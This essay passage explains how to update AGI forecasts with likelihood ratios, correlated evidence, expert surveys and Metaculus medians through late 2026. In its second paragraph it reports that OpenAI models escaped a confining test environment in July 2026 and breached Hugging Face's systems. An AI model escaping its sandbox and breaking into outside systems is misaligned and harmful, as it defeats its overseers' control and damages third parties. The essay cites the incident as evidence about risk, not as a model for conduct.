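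The events of September 2026 support the first part of their argument. Well-informed people disagreed about whether the same model was AGI, which would be strange if AGI were as unmistakable as an explosion. OpenAI's leaders had reached a similar view. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told an interviewer in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", according to Scientific American. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a point at which everyone would agree, and that it "hasn't played out like that at all".

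The claim that the effects will be slow is less well supported, because it extrapolates from technologies that people had to adopt before they had any effect. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment that was supposed to confine them and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which had not adopted them. Some abilities can evidently cause harm before businesses reorganize around them.

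A narrower threshold has proved more useful than the word AGI for decisions of this kind. OpenAI's safety rules define a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, at which a model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. When OpenAI found that Astra might reach that level, it slowed the release to do more safety testing and gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the model's strongest cyber abilities, without needing to decide first whether Astra was AGI.

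## How far conversation should move a forecast

Someone who was certain in 2023 that ChatGPT was not AGI still had to decide whether to expect AGI sooner because of it. How far a conversation should change a forecast depends on how surprising that conversation would be if AGI were still a long way off. If an assistant would talk just as well whether AGI was near or far off, the conversation is almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

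### A worked example

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. To use one, a forecaster turns a probability into odds, multiplies, and turns the result back into a probability:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | AGI is near) / P(observation | AGI is far)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks fluent chat assistants would be 90% likely to exist by now if AGI were near, and 60% likely if it were far. Talking to one is therefore evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Her odds become 1.5 to 9, and her probability rises to about 14%.

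Now suppose an assistant spends a month in an unfamiliar office job, learns from corrections, and becomes as reliable as a good new employee. She thinks this would be 50% likely by now if AGI were near and 5% likely if it were far. The ratio of 10 changes her original odds from 1:9 to 10:9, or a probability of about 53%. She considered this result less likely than fluent chat on either assumption, but it changes her forecast much more because it would rarely happen if AGI were far.

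The 60% matters most in the first calculation. A network trained on a huge amount of human text should write fluently if the training works at all, whether or not the same method can produce reliable work or lasting learning. Someone who believed that fluent conversation required a nearly complete mind might put the figure at 10%, and the same chat would raise her forecast to 50%.

The starting point matters too:

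| Starting probability | After the fluent chat (ratio 1.5) | After the month in an office (ratio 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 10% | 14% | 53% |
| 50% | 60% | 91% |

Two people can therefore agree about what a result means and still end up far apart. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, observed that people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organization often reach very different conclusions. (Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

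Nobody can look up the right likelihoods, because AGI has not arrived and, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has no resolved forecasts for checking anyone's judgement. After an impressive demonstration, a forecaster can also easily believe that she would have thought it nearly impossible. She can guard against this by writing down both likelihoods before she sees the result.

### Many people, one model

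By the spring of 2023 many people had found ChatGPT impressive, and the forecaster could easily give their agreement too much weight. If ten of her friends each had a fluent chat and she multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each of them, her odds grow by a factor of about 58 and her forecast rises from 10% to 87%.

That calculation is correct only if the ten observations are independent once we know whether AGI is near. But the friends all talked to the same program, so after the first fluent chat, the next one was almost certain to be fluent too, however far away AGI was. If the chance of another fluent chat is 99% when AGI is near and 98% when it is far, each extra chat multiplies the odds by only about 1.01, and all ten raise the forecast to about 15%.

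More users help establish what a model can do, especially if they try different tasks, and they can show that the first conversation was not a fluke. But once everyone knows that ChatGPT is fluent, another fluent conversation adds almost nothing to a forecast. Bard and Claude were only partly new evidence, because their developers trained them with similar methods on similar text.

Forecasters can also give too much weight to one another's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates, and they argued that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. But the researchers, bettors and model builders had all been watching the same few AI systems, so their agreement strengthens it less than it otherwise would.

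According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, many people revised their forecasts in November 2026 after a single METR report. He thought they should have made many of those changes months earlier, based on evidence that was already public. If ten people shorten their forecasts because of the same report, their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

### Level and rate

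Conversations with one model show how good it is now. A forecast also needs the rate of improvement from one system to the next on the same tasks, and a reason to expect that rate to continue. Imagine a test on which AGI would score 100 and today's assistant scores 40. If last year's assistant scored 30, steady progress would close the gap in six years. If it scored 10, the gap would close in two. A user who talks only to today's assistant can't tell which case applies.

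Many of ChatGPT's first users had nothing suitable to compare it with. People who went straight from a voice assistant like Siri to ChatGPT saw several years of research on language models as a single leap, while those who had used GPT-3 since 2020 saw a smaller step. Even careful users could be misled by launch dates, because the time between launches was a poor measure of the time between models. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT but had already existed in 2022.

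The rate also depends on the tasks. METR's time horizons have grown very quickly, but the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that they overstate what AI can do in real work. He used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of task that AI could complete at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's own research grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. His explanation is plausible, though. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy ones.

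A trend continues only if its causes do. Sarma and colleagues give some weight to trends in computing power and investment, and to scaling laws, the regular relationship between training resources and performance. On Patel's podcast, the AI researcher Charlie O'Neill thought the answer depended on how far the current combination of network design and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Beren Millidge thought it unlikely that AI would become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark while some gap with real work remained. His reason was that reinforcement learning already produces skills that carry over to new situations.

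### What AI researchers forecast

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers from June to August 2022 (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022), shortly before ChatGPT came out. It repeated nearly all the questions in October 2023. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much higher standard than matching people on most cognitive tasks. Another question was when machines could fully take over every occupation.

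Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, combined the answers by fitting a curve to each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability, then averaging the curves. The table shows when the average curve reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

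The forecast date for AI to do every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also found a date of 2060 in a 2019 survey that used a slightly different definition. After the 2022 forecast, the date moved by 13 years in little more than a year.

ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause, but the surveys do not isolate its effect, since there was no comparable group of AI researchers who had never heard of it. Grace and colleagues also list GPT-4, Bard, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude among the events between the surveys, along with two widely publicized letters about AI safety and governments' first steps towards regulation. The researchers had also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, though this apparently made little difference.

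The wording of the question changed the forecasts more than the year between the surveys did. In 2023, respondents who had to name the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who had to give probabilities for particular years put it 34 years away. In the latest survey, the dates for tasks and occupations are 56 years apart, even though it is hard to see which occupation would remain if machines could do every task better than people. The researchers could not explain this gap.

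Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 it moved later. This is partly because researchers already expected most of the tasks within ten years, which left less room for change. But the contrast also suggests that the events of that year affected their general view of AI more than their view of what it would be able to do next.

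The larger change may not have been an overreaction. Researchers in the 2023 survey thought it would be 27 years before AI could solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, OpenAI produced a proof concerning one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, though outside mathematicians had yet to confirm it.

Even the latest AI Impacts survey uses answers from December 2024, which the group published in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of the researchers it invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. A newer survey did not produce an earlier date. In spring 2026, the experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a median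 of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Their definition required a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

### Metaculus and its rules

The website Metaculus lets anyone forecast when an event will happen and revise the forecast at any time. Two of its questions concern AGI. Anthony (2020), a user of the site, wrote the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces the rules for the harder one, which omits the word "weakly".

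| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Solve puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam | Average at least 90% on questions from many fields |
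| Other skills | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with limited practice | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, and solve programming problems at the first attempt |

A single unified system must meet every condition of a question, so a company could not combine a chatbot with a separate game-playing program and claim success. The system must also pass the tests publicly.

The two Turing tests differ greatly. With a persona prompt, GPT-4.5 did better than the silver medal required, but its judges had five minutes and mostly made small talk. In the adversarial version, the organizers instruct judges to expose the machine and to ask difficult questions that favour people. Two hours would give such judges time to test memory, learning and consistency. They could also ask for something that most people would write but a commercial assistant would refuse to.

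The median on Metaculus is the date by which forecasters collectively give the event a 50% chance. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts under rules like these fell from about 50 years away to about five. Their review covers roughly the five years to 2025, so the fall began before ChatGPT, and only part of it can be a reaction to chat assistants. The median for weakly general AI was once even earlier. The person who set up Manifold's betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* recorded it as 18 October 2025. That date passed with the question still unsettled.

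Copies of the two questions show what happened next:

| Date of the copy | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | Not recorded |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | Not recorded | April 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

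Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, although models kept setting records on benchmarks such as FrontierMath. The passage of time could have caused the whole delay, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters were losing confidence.

In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would qualify before 9 January 2026, a 50% chance before 19 April 2027 and a 75% chance before 5 June 2030. That forecast implied roughly a 35% chance before late July 2026. No system had qualified by then, and updating the forecast on that fact alone moves its median to somewhere in 2029. The forecasters' actual median in late July 2026 was August 2028, so they had become slightly more optimistic than that update would have made them.

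This estimate is rough because it requires a guess about the shape of the curve between the three known dates, and because some forecasters don't keep their forecasts up to date. The copy of 26 October 2026 shows that Metaculus still had a quarter of the probability before 23 September, a date that had passed more than a month earlier.

The rules could also have made the forecast date later. A better score on FrontierMath meets none of the conditions, and one Manifold bettor cited the requirement for a unified system and the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as reasons to bet against weak AGI. Companies earn little by mastering that game, and the Loebner Prize no longer exists, so the median partly reflects when forecasters expect someone to run the tests.

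Some forecasters did move their dates later in late 2025. The best known was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI could program autonomously in 2027 and then improve itself. He and his co-authors moved autonomous programming to the early 2030s. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report on a Guardian article, AI risk expert Malcolm Murray said many others had chosen later dates as they realized how uneven AI's abilities were. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, welcomed the change and wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2027.

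Within a year the movement had reversed. Kokotajlo's group shortened its forecasts in November 2026, and by then both Metaculus medians were earlier than in July. In the meantime, GPT-6 Astra had come out and two prominent executives had said that AGI was here. As with ChatGPT and the surveys, we can't tell from the dates alone which of these events changed people's minds.

### How much the early assistants should have counted

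A forecaster who became much more optimistic in 2023 could have given a good reason that had little to do with fluency. GPT-4 could do many kinds of task that nobody had trained it for individually, whereas previously a new ability had tended to require a new program. If every ability needed its own breakthrough, a system like GPT-4 would have been very unlikely in 2023, so its existence was strong evidence against expecting a long wait for AGI on those grounds.

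In the article that Antena 3 summarized, Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organization SaferAI, said the term AGI had made sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go, but meant less now that they were fairly general.

The best case for changing a forecast only slightly is that a chat could not test the missing abilities. A few minutes of chat don't show whether an assistant can reliably complete weeks of work, and because ChatGPT forgot each conversation, nobody could find out how well it would learn a job from experience. Murray argued that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require many more of the practical skills that people need in a complicated world.

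In the illustrative example, failing the month-long office test has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. ChatGPT would certainly have failed. If the forecaster counts both this failure and the fluent chat, her forecast falls from 10% to about 8%. That drop may be too large, since a missing ability could be developed in ten years. If she thinks an early assistant would probably have failed the office test even with AGI ten years away, her forecast stays close to 14%.

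How much GPT-4 should have changed someone's forecast depends on why she expected AGI to take a long time. She should have changed it a great deal if she thought each ability would need a separate program, but only slightly if she was mainly worried about reliability and lasting learning, because she had seen little evidence on either.

How much a forecaster could learn from ChatGPT also depended on what she already knew. If she had followed GPT-3 since 2020, she already knew that one model could attempt many kinds of task, so she learned less from ChatGPT than a newcomer did. She could learn more from GPT-4's large lead over GPT-3.5 on the simulated bar exam, because both models took the same test.
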